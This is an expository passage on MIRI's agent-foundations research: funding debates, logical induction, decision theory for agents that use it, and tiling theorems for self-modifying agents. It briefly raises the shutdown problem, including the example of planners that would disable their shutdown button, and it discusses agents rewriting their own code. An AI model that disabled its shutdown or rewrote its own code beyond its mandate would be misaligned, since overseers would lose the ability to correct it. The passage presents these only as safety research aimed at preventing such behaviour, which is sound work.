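2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.
4. So designers need such a description before they build advanced AI.

Dewey agreed that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic and that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfying. He doubted that MIRI's research would produce a description that designers could use, and he expressed his doubts as rough probabilities.

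He gave the research about a 25 per cent chance of applying to early advanced AI. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design the system or fix its faults. AIXI is an idealised agent that predicts its environment by a form of Solomonoff induction and maximises its reward. It was close to what MIRI wanted but did not seem to have been useful for real systems. One could perhaps describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that might not explain how the network works or why it fails.

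Dewey gave a mature version of the work about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping if there were little other alignment research. He had lowered this estimate because few AI researchers championed the work. He was also about 75 per cent confident that training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was a more promising line of research, which brought his final estimate to around 10 per cent. Dewey did not derive these numbers from a formula, and he expected some of his judgements to prove wrong.

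The step from 25 to 20 per cent depends heavily on whose opinion counts. Dewey thought that MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory. Few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social barriers and poor communication, but he knew a few who had studied the work seriously and thought well of it. He did not excuse the lack of interest in agent design in the same way. His technical advisors had studied that work and were mostly unconvinced. A commenter pointed out that all four advisors either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Another replied that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach and later moved away from it.

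Dewey thought a 10 per cent chance was enough reason to continue the research, since hardly anyone else would fund it. He thought MIRI was about the right size to do it.

Soares replied that he would not put the third premise so strongly. He expected that a system with a serious design flaw would most likely not work at all, or would be so obviously misaligned that its developers would not use it. He was concerned that small early decisions can make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to a choice that the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security flaws decades later.

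Soares also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory is useful, because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already had. He preferred the examples of Bayesian probability and the work of Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. These are good examples of useful theory, but none is a complete description of an AI system, which is what Dewey had asked about, so they support a more modest aim. A commenter suggested temporal logic as a possible model for that aim. Programmers use it to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it". It doesn't describe most of a program, but it helps programmers avoid a type of error that is otherwise very easy to make.

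Other commenters questioned the comparison with learning from people. One worried that Christiano's version of that research looked more promising only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that he was already writing code for it, which made it easier to criticise. He added that MIRI would eventually face many of the same difficulties, since logical inductors have reliability problems similar to those of machine learning. So he argued that researchers should concentrate on the problems both approaches share.

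### The grant of $3.75 million

In the same year, Open Philanthropy recommended a new grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. This came to $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016.

The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Until then, the funder had found no comparable researcher who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

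A single review is a small basis for such a change, and the funder said it would not normally make a grant of this size on that basis alone. Its advisors' views still left it sceptical on balance, and it had become more confident only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The new review was good evidence about the quality of the mathematics, but it did not resolve Dewey's doubt about whether it would apply to real systems.

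### Is rationality more like momentum or fitness?

Whether the mathematics applies may depend on whether rationality has a precise theory. This question is usually called "realism about rationality", after a mindset that the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo described and named in September 2018. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* notes that people do not agree on what the disagreement is.

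Ngo compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body, genes and environment. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum. Ngo thought it was probably more like fitness, since human brains and neural networks are both so messy.

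One critic replied that biologists do have a mathematical theory of fitness, which defines it as an organism's expected number of descendants. A general theory can be simple even when every case is complicated, just as the physics of planets is simpler than a description of the coastline of Africa.

Demski agreed with Ngo that rationality was closer to fitness, but did not think this counted against the research, since biologists have good reason to want a theory of evolution even though it cannot give them an exact formula for each animal. Ngo then restated his doubt, saying that fitness makes sense as a concept but "perfect fitness" does not. He thought perfect rationality might be equally meaningless, yet MIRI seemed to study mostly that limit. Demski answered that logical induction was an attempt to get away from perfect rationality by describing how a limited reasoner improves.

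Logical induction gives some support to each of them, since its prices are computable but its guarantees hold only in the long run.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, wanted precision for a different reason. A programmer can add two numbers without thinking about electrical circuits, because each layer of the computer does almost exactly what the layer above it requires. Shah argued that people can build many layers only on a theory this exact, and that an imprecise theory can guide work on things directly related to it but not much beyond. He expected any theory of rationality to be imprecise, and MIRI's theories would have to influence machine learning before they could influence advanced AI.

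Another participant pointed out that engineers can also build on imperfect parts if they know how large the errors are. A computer may keep working when some of its transistors fail, because its designers allowed for this. Shah accepted the principle but doubted that a theory of rationality would come with useful limits on its errors. Ngo has since come to endorse something very close to the realism he once criticised.

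### Four cases for the research

Part of the trouble was that supporters and critics often had different arguments in mind. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four of them:

| Case | What the research would provide |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that is useful for AI safety |
| Deconfusion | A clearer understanding of agents, with or without an exact theory |
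| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced AI that its designers understand |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any given agent will do |

The last three are arguments that this is the most important kind of safety research, so they work only if research on the safety of machine learning is unlikely to succeed by itself. Dewey's preference for learning from people directly challenged this premise. A funder that supports several approaches at once does not need to accept the premise, and both grants to MIRI made sense without it.

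*Incidental utility* is the easiest case to defend. Logical induction solved a problem that earlier attempts had not. Dai, one of the researchers whom Rice and Manheim cite, argues that decision theory helps people understand how an AI's decisions could go wrong. The main objection is that such research might also help people build more powerful AI, and Dai gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory. The danger seems small for an algorithm as slow as the logical inductor, but it might be greater for a practical successor.

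*Deconfusion* requires that the research make people less confused, and that this help even without an exact theory. The work on shutdown meets both conditions fairly well, since it corrected the natural idea that designers can simply add an off switch. Even Shah accepted that correcting this mistake is valuable, because the mistake directly concerns AI systems. He was less convinced by work further removed from AI systems, which would include most of the papers in the 2016 review.

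Supporters of this case also hold that alignment is hopeless without such understanding. They argue this mainly from history, comparing the present situation to planning a flight to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. But people have also built useful machines before they had the relevant theory, including steam engines before thermodynamics. Ngo added that research on machine learning can reduce confusion too.

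*Precise specification* requires that an exact theory of rationality exists and that designers can use it. Demski expects people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Christiano doubts that an exact theory exists, because he expects the details of good reasoning to be messy, while Dewey thought that even a correct theory might take too many resources to apply. Logical induction shows that an exact theory of one part of reasoning is possible. It does not yet support the premise that designers can use such a theory, because no one can run the algorithm on problems of a useful size.

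*Prediction* is the most ambitious case, and Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who had made it. John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, pursues this goal. Taken literally, it is impossible, because Rice's theorem (named after a different Rice) implies that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever produce a given output. The theory would have to cover a restricted class of agents or give only approximate answers. Wentworth has something like this in mind, since he compares his goal to statistical mechanics, which predicts the behaviour of large collections of particles without calculating everything from quantum mechanics.

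Rice and Manheim condense the debate into a logical formula in which the existence of a predictive theory is enough to complete this case. The formula omits a premise they mention elsewhere in the paper, that the theory must also help people align AI. If the engineers could predict that every planner they know how to build would disable its shutdown button, they would know not to install any of them, but they would still need a design for one that leaves the button alone.

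## Using logical inductors to make decisions, 2016–2023

Logical induction supplies probabilities, but a self-modifying agent also needs a rule for using them to choose actions. The obvious rule is to calculate the expected utility of each action, given that the agent takes it, and choose the action with the highest. The water program would compare the expected utility of installing the new planner with that of keeping the old one. But it will do only one of these, so it may never get evidence to test its beliefs about the other.

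### Beliefs about actions the agent never takes

A conditional probability is a ratio:

P(pressure holds | install) = P(install and pressure holds) / P(install).

Suppose the program is almost certain that it will not install the planner, so P(install) is 0.0001. If the market prices "install and pressure holds" at 0.00009, the ratio of that price to P(install) is 90 per cent. At 0.00001, it is 10 per cent. A pricing error of 0.00008 can therefore reverse the decision. If P(install) is 0, the ratio is undefined.

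Garrabrant (2017) showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that such an error can last forever. In his example, an agent takes either a $5 note or a $10 note every day, and its utility is the amount it takes. It chooses by comparing a logical inductor's conditional expectations. One trader starts with most of the market's wealth and makes conditional bets, which are void if their condition turns out false. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the 5, and nothing if it takes the 10. At the resulting prices, the agent takes the 5. The bet about the 5 was accurate and the bet about the 10 is void, so the trader loses no money and can do the same the next day.

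A reader suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the probability of each action above some minimum. This would not work, because the wealthy trader loses money only if the agent takes the 10, whatever probability the market assigns to that action.

Agents that act on proofs can make the same mistake, as Demski and Garrabrant explain. Suppose an agent searches for proofs about what each note would bring, takes the 5 if it finds a proof that the 5 is better, and otherwise takes the 10. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets $5, and if it takes the 10, it gets nothing":

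1. If S is provable, an agent with enough time finds the proof and takes the 5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true because its condition is false.
3. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent's theory can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable, and the agent takes the 5.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post noted that logical inductors can handle this simple problem if they obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" exactly and give proved statements probability 1. Problems are harder when the agent cannot prove what its actions would lead to and has to generalise from experience.

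An agent can gain that experience by exploring, which means taking each action with a small probability ε at moments it cannot predict. It then learns what the $10 note is worth and takes it almost every time. But random actions can be disastrous. For example, an agent running a water supply should not occasionally install a planner it believes to be bad.

Garrabrant thought a larger problem with exploration was that an action can have different results when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it as a rule. Suppose the agent also receives $100 times the probability the market gives to its taking the $5. An agent that nearly always takes the $5 gets about $105 a day. On the rare days when it explores by taking the $10, the market still gives the $5 a high probability, so the agent gets about $110. It therefore learns to take the $10, the market's probability for the $5 falls to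 near zero, and the agent's income drops to little more than $10 a day.

Demski and Garrabrant made this difficulty central to their account of embedded agents. To maximise something, an agent needs a function from its actions to results. The designer of a decision problem has such a function because they stand outside the problem and can imagine putting a different agent into it. An agent inside the world sees only that world, in which it takes one particular action. The same difficulty affects trust in successors, since an agent cannot judge a successor without some idea of what would happen if it built that successor.

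### Eisenstat's tiling result

Sam Eisenstat, a researcher at MIRI, found a tiling result for logical inductors by giving the agent a function U from its choices to utility, which embedded agents lack. The agent chooses 0 or 1 on each of infinitely many turns, and U assigns a utility to every infinite sequence of choices. U is computable and continuous. Continuity means that a long enough initial part of the sequence determines the utility to any desired precision.

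The agent evaluates an action *a* on turn n by inserting it into the formula for U:

Eₙ[U(past actions, a, whatever I do later)].

The agent takes the action with the higher value. This calculation does not divide by the probability of *a*, so it still works when *a* is improbable. The agent can also revisit past decisions and calculate what another choice would have brought.

Because U is continuous, later choices affect it less and less. Without rescaling, any two ways of choosing would eventually look equally good, and a theorem about trust in the limit would be trivial. Eisenstat therefore rescales the utility on each turn so that the amount at stake does not shrink to zero.

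The theorem compares the agent choosing its own next k actions with any efficient program B choosing them, after which the agent would take over again. As n grows, the rescaled gain the agent expects from using B approaches zero or is negative, so in the limit the agent has no reason to hand over those k decisions.

For k = 2, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that B chooses today's action. Tomorrow, the agent will pick whichever action it then considers best, so it will not expect B to choose better.
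2. A logical inductor's present expectation agrees in the limit with what it expects its later expectation to be. So today, the agent already thinks that letting B choose twice is no better than letting B choose once.
3. The agent takes the action it considers best today, so letting B choose once is no better than keeping control.

Each further decision adds another round of the same reasoning. The proof assumes that the agent's expected utility for acting in its usual way approaches its expected utility for the specific action it will pick. It also assumes a computable bound on how fast the two values approach each other. Both assumptions must hold even if another program chose up to k of the past actions.

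### What the result does not cover

The theorem establishes a form of self-trust without any proof that the later actions are safe, but B must be a program that the agent could run in advance. The proof replaces "whatever B does" with B's actual choices, so it fails if B uses the inductor's future prices, and in practice also if B responds to a complicated environment. This excludes successors like the water program's much faster new planner. The proof also spells out the agent's own later decisions as specific actions, which is hard to reconcile with the Vingean principle.

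Because the formula U depends only on the agent's actions, it cannot represent a world containing someone who predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which contains $1,000. Eisenstat's agent recomputes its past choices with the prediction held fixed, finds that taking both boxes always adds $1,000, and learns to take both. Conditional probabilities can represent such predictors, but they work badly for long sequences of unusual actions. For example, if an agent departs from its habits on one turn in a hundred, independently each time, the probability of ten departures in a row is 10⁻²⁰.

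The starting assumption fails if the environment simulates the agent and punishes whatever action the simulation picks. The agent then expects 0 from acting in its usual way but 1/2 from each specific action. If the environment keeps simulating the old code after a rewrite, the agent has a reason to rewrite itself. The assumption also requires the agent to have sensible expectations about histories that never happened, but agents get no feedback about actions they do not take, especially rewriting their own source code.

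Other obstacles concern how the agent refers to itself. A logical inductor does not concentrate on relevant sentences, so its traders need a list of the agent's past actions to find the sentences about the agent's own situation. The agent could instead describe its history as "the actions this program takes", but that description would become inaccurate once the agent changed its program. One remedy is to define the history so that the nth agent in the chain of successors chooses the nth action.

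Forgetting causes a similar mismatch. Suppose B takes over for a while, and the later agent no longer remembers B's first action. The later agent will assume that it acted as usual at that point and evaluate the wrong history. Its opinion is then a poor guide for the present agent, so the proof covers only the period the agent can remember.

Finally, k is fixed. To trust itself over a growing number of turns, the agent would need a growing number of approximations to be accurate at once. Each eventually becomes accurate, but new ones keep arriving, so there may never be a day when all of them are good enough. The agent may therefore believe that a long plan would succeed if carried out and still not start it, because at every step there is a small doubt about whether it will continue.

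LessWrong's list of posts on tiling includes another attempt from about 2018, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. But in 2025, Demski still said that researchers had studied tiling mainly for agents that reason logically.

### Bounded inductive rationality

A different response is to require the agent to try actions, rather than ask what an untaken action would have brought. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, considers an agent that faces a new set of options in each round, chooses one, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards of the other options are undefined.

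A hypothesis is a rule, usually a fast program, that recommends an option in every round and attaches a promised reward to it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) for a set of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendations, and the hypothesis must accumulate an ever worse record.

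The record is the sum, over all the tests, of the reward minus the promise.

This solves the problem of the two notes. Suppose the $10 note is worth 1 and the $5 note 0.5, and consider the hypothesis "take the 10 and get 1". This hypothesis is always right, so its record stays at 0 however often it is tested. The agent may therefore estimate its reward at less than 1 only finitely many times. Since its estimates cannot exceed its rewards on average, it has to take the $10 note almost every time. The wealthy trader's trick no longer works, because hypotheses make promises only about the options they recommend, so none of them can keep the agent away from another option by falsely claiming that it is bad.

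Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if a fast program can identify an option with a guaranteed minimum reward in each round, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of those minimums. The same holds for options whose rewards look random to any reasoner with the agent's computing power. For example, an agent that repeatedly chooses between a distant binary digit of π and a fixed payment will learn to take the digit when the payment is below 1/2, provided nobody can predict the digits within the time limit.

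The theory also handles a choice on which a logically omniscient agent fails. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that knew it would take the 1/2 would also know that the other option was worth 1, and would switch. A BRIA takes the 1/2 in almost every round, because the other option pays 0 whenever the BRIA chooses it.

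Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth, but every hypothesis receives a small allowance. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so none is excluded forever, while the total allowance paid per round shrinks to zero. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers.

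It can still learn extremely slowly. In one suitable schedule, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Hypothesis number 1,000 would then need more than 10^200,000 rounds to accumulate 1/2, the amount it needs to match a rival that reliably delivers 1/2.

When two BRIAs play a game, each one's average payoff eventually reaches at least what its best fixed move would guarantee. They can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where many other learning methods always end in defection. But the theorem allows almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than this minimum, so it does not ensure cooperation.

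The theory is hard to apply to self-modification for two reasons. Its agents pursue only the reward in the current round, whereas the main effects of a new planner come later. It also guarantees only long-run averages, which a finite number of disasters does not change. If a hypothesis kept predicting a perfect week from an unsafe planner, the agent would keep testing it until its record was bad enough. An agent should be able to avoid successors that would destroy the water supply without having to test them first.

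Oesterheld and colleagues considered maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities, but rejected this because of the problem with untaken actions. Random exploration would help, but they did not think rationality should require it. They left open whether a stronger version of their criterion could give an agent the coherent beliefs of a logical inductor.

### Deciding as if one had not yet calculated

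Even an agent with good beliefs about actions it doesn't take may want to change its own decision rule. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability, and can show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at reasoning about Alice, then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars.

If Alice's card is low, showing it brings p down to 0 and costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, p is always 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. Before the draw, she would like to commit to hiding every card, but once she sees a low card, she will want to show it. An agent that decides this way has a reason to rewrite itself, so its decision rule does not tile.

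Updateless decision theory (UDT) has the agent do what it would have wanted to commit to before it saw the card. This is straightforward if the agent has a sensible prior to go back to. But suppose that the card is high if a certain distant digit of π is even, and that Alice has calculated the digit. To follow UDT, she would need reasonable beliefs from before the calculation. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, and its later prices already reflect the answer. Garrabrant called this the lack of "updatelessness for computations".

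One idea was to use a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that sees no theorems. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this does not help. The digits of π have a short description, while a sequence that follows π for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer one. A powerful universal inductor that considers such a sequence therefore already expects the true digits. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* offered a substitute for updatelessness that assumed a solution to the problem of untaken actions.

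A more practical method, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, runs a logical inductor briefly to choose a policy for using what a longer run will reveal. This handles several of the standard puzzles but, as the post acknowledges, does not promise the kind of insight a real solution would bring. If the short run stops too early, the prices may be nonsense, and if it stops too late, the agent may already know what it was supposed to ignore. *Doubts about Updatelessness* records growing uncertainty about whether an agent could be updateless in full generality.

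In the summer of 2023, Martín Soto worked on the problem with Demski during a research fellowship. Soto's CV lists the resulting technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, which they wrote with Alex Appel. They added conditions to logical induction, which let them define a version of UDT, and one of their goals was a tiling result. Demski later wrote that this version was "not a very good one" and that the work did not lead to a tiling theorem.

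He went on to describe several problems that any such theory has to solve. Besides the arbitrary early prices, one problem is that a logical inductor has no price for a sentence describing its whole state of belief. UDT needs such prices because it averages over everything the agent might observe, and for a reasoner that learns by calculating, an observation has to include that whole state. On any given day, the inductor prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced. The theory also needs sensible expectations given statements such as "in this state of belief, I take action a", which again raises the problem of untaken actions.

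Soto came to doubt the aim as well as the method. In the discussion of his post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, since it can respond to that information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self must still decide which information should affect later actions. Using more information helps the agent respond well, but sometimes lets others exploit the agent. He argued that no rule settles this tradeoff independently of the agent's early beliefs, so agents with different early beliefs may fail to coordinate.

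Another reader proposed a compromise in which agents learn from calculations in the ordinary way and are updateless only about observations. This would never discourage an agent from thinking clearly, and it would not require a sensible prior over mathematics. The reader accepted that such an agent would lose some value, but suggested that it could recover part of the loss by committing itself in advance, for example by building another agent. This may be acceptable in practice, but an agent does not tile if it has to build a different kind of agent to get what it wants.

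## Tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, 2024–2026

Updateless decision theory should leave an agent with no reason to rewrite itself, because the agent already does whatever it would have wanted to commit to. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009, but the first published proof that such agents tile apparently came in March 2025, in *Understanding Trust* by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport. Löb's theorem does not stop their agents from tiling, because they maximise expected utility and do not have to prove that a successor is safe, a point Armstrong had made in 2013. Demski has since lost interest in agents that act only on proofs. He thinks that results about probabilities can be strong enough, and that the devices they need look less suspicious.

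In these theorems, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to change the other when it has the chance. Trust is always relative to a particular set of possible changes, and the theorems differ mainly in which changes they allow and what the agent must know about itself.

### A coin and two buttons

Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, shows what being updateless involves. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. The agent knows these rules and sees the coin land heads.

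An agent that updates on the coin keeps its $10, because paying can no longer gain it anything. Before the flip, however, committing to pay was worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45 on average, compared with nothing for committing to refuse. Given the chance, the agent would have rewritten itself into one that pays. A UDT agent evaluates its actions by its prior, the probabilities it had before it saw the coin, so it pays without rewriting itself.

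Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. In situation o, it takes the action a with the highest value of

E[u | I do a in situation o],

where u is the agent's utility and E is the expectation under its prior. Dai noticed that this rule fails when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone offers the agent a red button and a green one, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now round two, and offers the buttons again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing for one of each.

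Let q be the probability it gives to pressing red in the other round, whatever it does in this one. Then:

- Pressing red is worth 5q.
- Pressing green is worth 10(1 − q).

Red is better when 5q > 10 − 10q, which means q > 2/3. With q at 0.8, for example, red is worth $4 and green only $2. The agent reasons the same way in both rounds, presses red twice, and gets $5. Its low opinion of its other self turns out to be correct, and it never finds out that it could have had $10. (If nobody told the agent which round it was in, both rounds would be the same situation. A single choice would then settle both, and UDT 1.0 would press green.)

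In 2010, Dai corrected this with UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. A policy assigns an action to every situation. The four possible policies for the two rounds are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, so UDT 1.1 chooses the $10 policy and presses green twice.

The button game also shows why UDT 1.0 cannot tile in every case. If the agent could press green in round one and also rewrite its code to press green in round two, that action would be worth $10, more than either button alone, so the agent would rewrite itself.

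### Rewriting as a change of policy

Demski and his co-authors describe a self-modifying action by which policy entries it replaces. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from the outside but leaves the code unchanged. For example, a robot might alter its own circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to.

One obtains the effective policy by replacing each self-modifying action in a policy with its lookalike and writing the changes that action would have made directly into the policy. The effective policy behaves exactly like the original but contains no self-modification. The model assumes that this process always ends in a single policy, which excludes rewrites that keep undoing each other.

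A tiling theorem also has to assume that the environment is fair, since an environment could simply punish agents for keeping their code. Yudkowsky's idea of fairness is that an environment may punish an agent for what it does, such as walking east, but not for how it thinks or what language its programmers used. The version in Theorem 1, Policy Fairness, requires two policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility. The theorem states that UDT 1.1 then never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification:

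1. Take any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy.
2. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
3. So for every self-modifying policy, there is an ordinary one that is just as good.

This is too easy to be informative about trust, because UDT 1.1 settles everything in one calculation and leaves no later decision for the agent to trust or distrust. A real agent also could not work this way. With two possible actions in each of a hundred situations, it would have to compare 2^100 policies before acting. UDT 1.0 is the more interesting case because the Vingean principle requires trust in decisions that the agent has not yet worked out.

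Theorem 2, the theorem for UDT 1.0, has to exclude problems like the button game. It does so by assuming Policy Coordination, which requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent actually follows, the agent judges each action in that policy at least as good as its own action in the same situation. An agent with q above 2/3 violates this assumption because it judges each green press worse than a red one, even though pressing green twice is the better policy.

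The two-line proof is by contradiction. If UDT 1.0 strictly preferred a self-modifying action, Policy Fairness would still imply that its effective policy is just as good as its actual policy. Policy Coordination would then imply that the agent judges the lookalike action at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

Demski and his co-authors were also dissatisfied with this. The agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good, and the proof uses nothing about how it makes them.

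### Trusting a choice not yet made

Theorem 3 has the agent reason about its own decision rule. Suppose the water program must choose on Monday how far to fill a storage tank, and on Friday, without a reading of the tank, whether to open a gate. It assigns these expected utilities to the four combinations:

| | Gate shut on Friday | Gate open on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank on Monday | 90 | 60 |
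| Leave it half full | 80 | 70 |

On Monday it could also install a patch, which fills the tank and rewrites the code so that the gate stays shut on Friday. The theorem gives conditions under which the program has no reason to prefer the patch to an ordinary action:

- *Limited Self-Modification.* Each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other situation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
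- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* A self-modifying action has the same expected utility as its lookalike combined with the forced response. The patch is worth 90, the same as filling the tank and keeping the gate shut in the ordinary way.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* The agent considers the best combination of actions for the two situations. It must expect at least as much utility from "on Friday I do whatever belongs to the best combination" as from the best combination itself.
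- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the best action for Friday considered alone is also the one that belongs to the best combination.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0. It need not know which action the rule will select.

The proof is a chain of comparisons that starts with the patch and ends with an ordinary action:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the patch is worth the same as its lookalike on Monday with the gate shut on Friday.
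2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action on Monday and any action on Friday.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best combination is worth no more than the best ordinary action on Monday together with "on Friday I do whatever belongs to the best combination".
4. By Action Coordination, the agent can replace the quoted statement with "on Friday I do whatever is best considered alone".
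5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it is already certain of that, so the statement adds nothing and can be dropped.
6. So the patch is worth no more than the best ordinary action on Monday.

The argument depends on distinguishing an abstract description of an action from its name. The agent can know "I do whatever is best on Friday" without knowing that the best action is the one named in "I keep the gate shut on Friday". The paper marks named actions with special quotation marks. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* had earlier used underlining for a similar purpose.

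The button game violates Action Coordination when q is above 2/3, because red is then the best choice for round two considered alone, but green belongs to the best combination. An earlier version of the theorem, which the paper keeps in an appendix, had a stricter condition: the agent had to be certain that learning one of its choices would never change which action is best elsewhere. The button game breaks this condition for every q, because an agent that learns it pressed red in one round should also press red in the other. Action Coordination allows an agent with q below 2/3.

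Theorem 3 is an advance on Policy Coordination because the result depends partly on the agent's knowledge of its own rule. It still covers very little of what people mean by self-improvement. A new planner would change the water program's response in almost every situation, but the theorem allows a change in only one. The rewrite also has to succeed with certainty. Demski and his co-authors expect that others can relax the limit considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn from experience, because such an agent cannot see all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

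More importantly, fairness excludes the main reason to build a successor, which is to think faster. The new planner would help the water program because it is a hundred times faster, but the agents in this model find the best action however long the calculation would take, so they gain nothing from speed.

### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

Demski and his co-authors worried most about the assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle.

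The table shows what can go wrong. Suppose the water program knows all four values but has not compared them, and thinks there is an even chance that its calculation will favour opening the gate. If it keeps those values, filling the tank and leaving Friday's decision to its later self is worth ½ × 90 + ½ × 60 = 75. The patch is worth 90, so the program installs it. Any program could compare four numbers, but one with billions of possible responses might know the value of each response it examines and still not know which is highest.

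One could try to justify the assumption by supposing that the program believes its later calculation gives accurate values on average. It should then expect the highest of those values to be at least as high as its present estimate for any one action. But a program that trusts its later calculation in this way is already close to trusting itself, and the theorem does not explain where that trust comes from.

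The assumption also creates a problem of self-reference, because it places one expectation inside another, which requires the prior to describe itself. The reflection principle of 2013 allows for such a prior but gives no way to compute it.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorems rule out only a strict preference for self-modification. In the table, the patch and an ordinary decision to fill the tank are both worth 90, and the program may choose either. A designer who wanted the program to leave its code alone would have to add a tie-breaking rule.

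### Bayesian logical induction

A more realistic theorem needs an agent that is unsure of its own calculations. Logical induction provides one, but its early probabilities are arbitrary, so they make a poor prior for UDT. Demski and his co-authors wanted an agent that could ignore a bad prior once it had better information, unless it had a reason not to.

They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega flips a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and shows the agent some practice flips before the real one. In one version, Omega rewards the agent after tails if it would have paid after heads, given the same practice flips. UDT 1.1 should pay if the probability of heads on the real flip is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight practice flips, that probability is 9/10, so the agent pays. After ten in ten, it is 11/12, so the agent refuses. The agent therefore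 behaves as if it had updated on the practice flips.

In another version, Omega averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen and pays $100 with the probability that the agent would have paid. Agreeing to pay after any one series now raises the agent's chance of a reward in every case where the coin lands tails. This gain always exceeds the $10 cost, so UDT 1.1 pays regardless of the practice flips. UDT 1.1 therefore updates on the flips if and only if Omega does.

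To treat calculation the same way, UDT has to count each complete list of prices as an observation, but a logical inductor doesn't assign a sensible price to a sentence long enough to state the whole list.

Eisenstat's unpublished proposal, Bayesian logical induction, supplies the missing prices. On any day, the market prices a finite number of "small" sentences. The criterion places almost no constraint on the rest, provided that the number of small sentences grows faster than any polynomial. Eisenstat therefore leaves the small sentences nearly as they are, rounding their prices so that only finitely many lists are possible for each day, and sets the other prices by three rules:

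- Given that the price list on some later day will be Q, today's price for a sentence φ is whatever Q assigns to it.
- Given the lists for several later days, the latest one decides.
- Today's price for φ equals the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by the probability of each list.

If φ costs 60 cents today and will cost either 50 or 90 cents on tomorrow's price list, the list with the 50-cent price must have probability 3/4 and the other 1/4. When the new list arrives, the agent can update on it by the standard rules of probability, as it would on any other observation. UDT then has a set of possible observations to plan for, and a policy becomes a function from price lists to actions.

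However, the rules are too loose, because they also allow an agent to be certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's. The average then comes out right automatically, but the agent will have given probability 0 to any price change that occurs, even though its small sentences may predict that prices will change.

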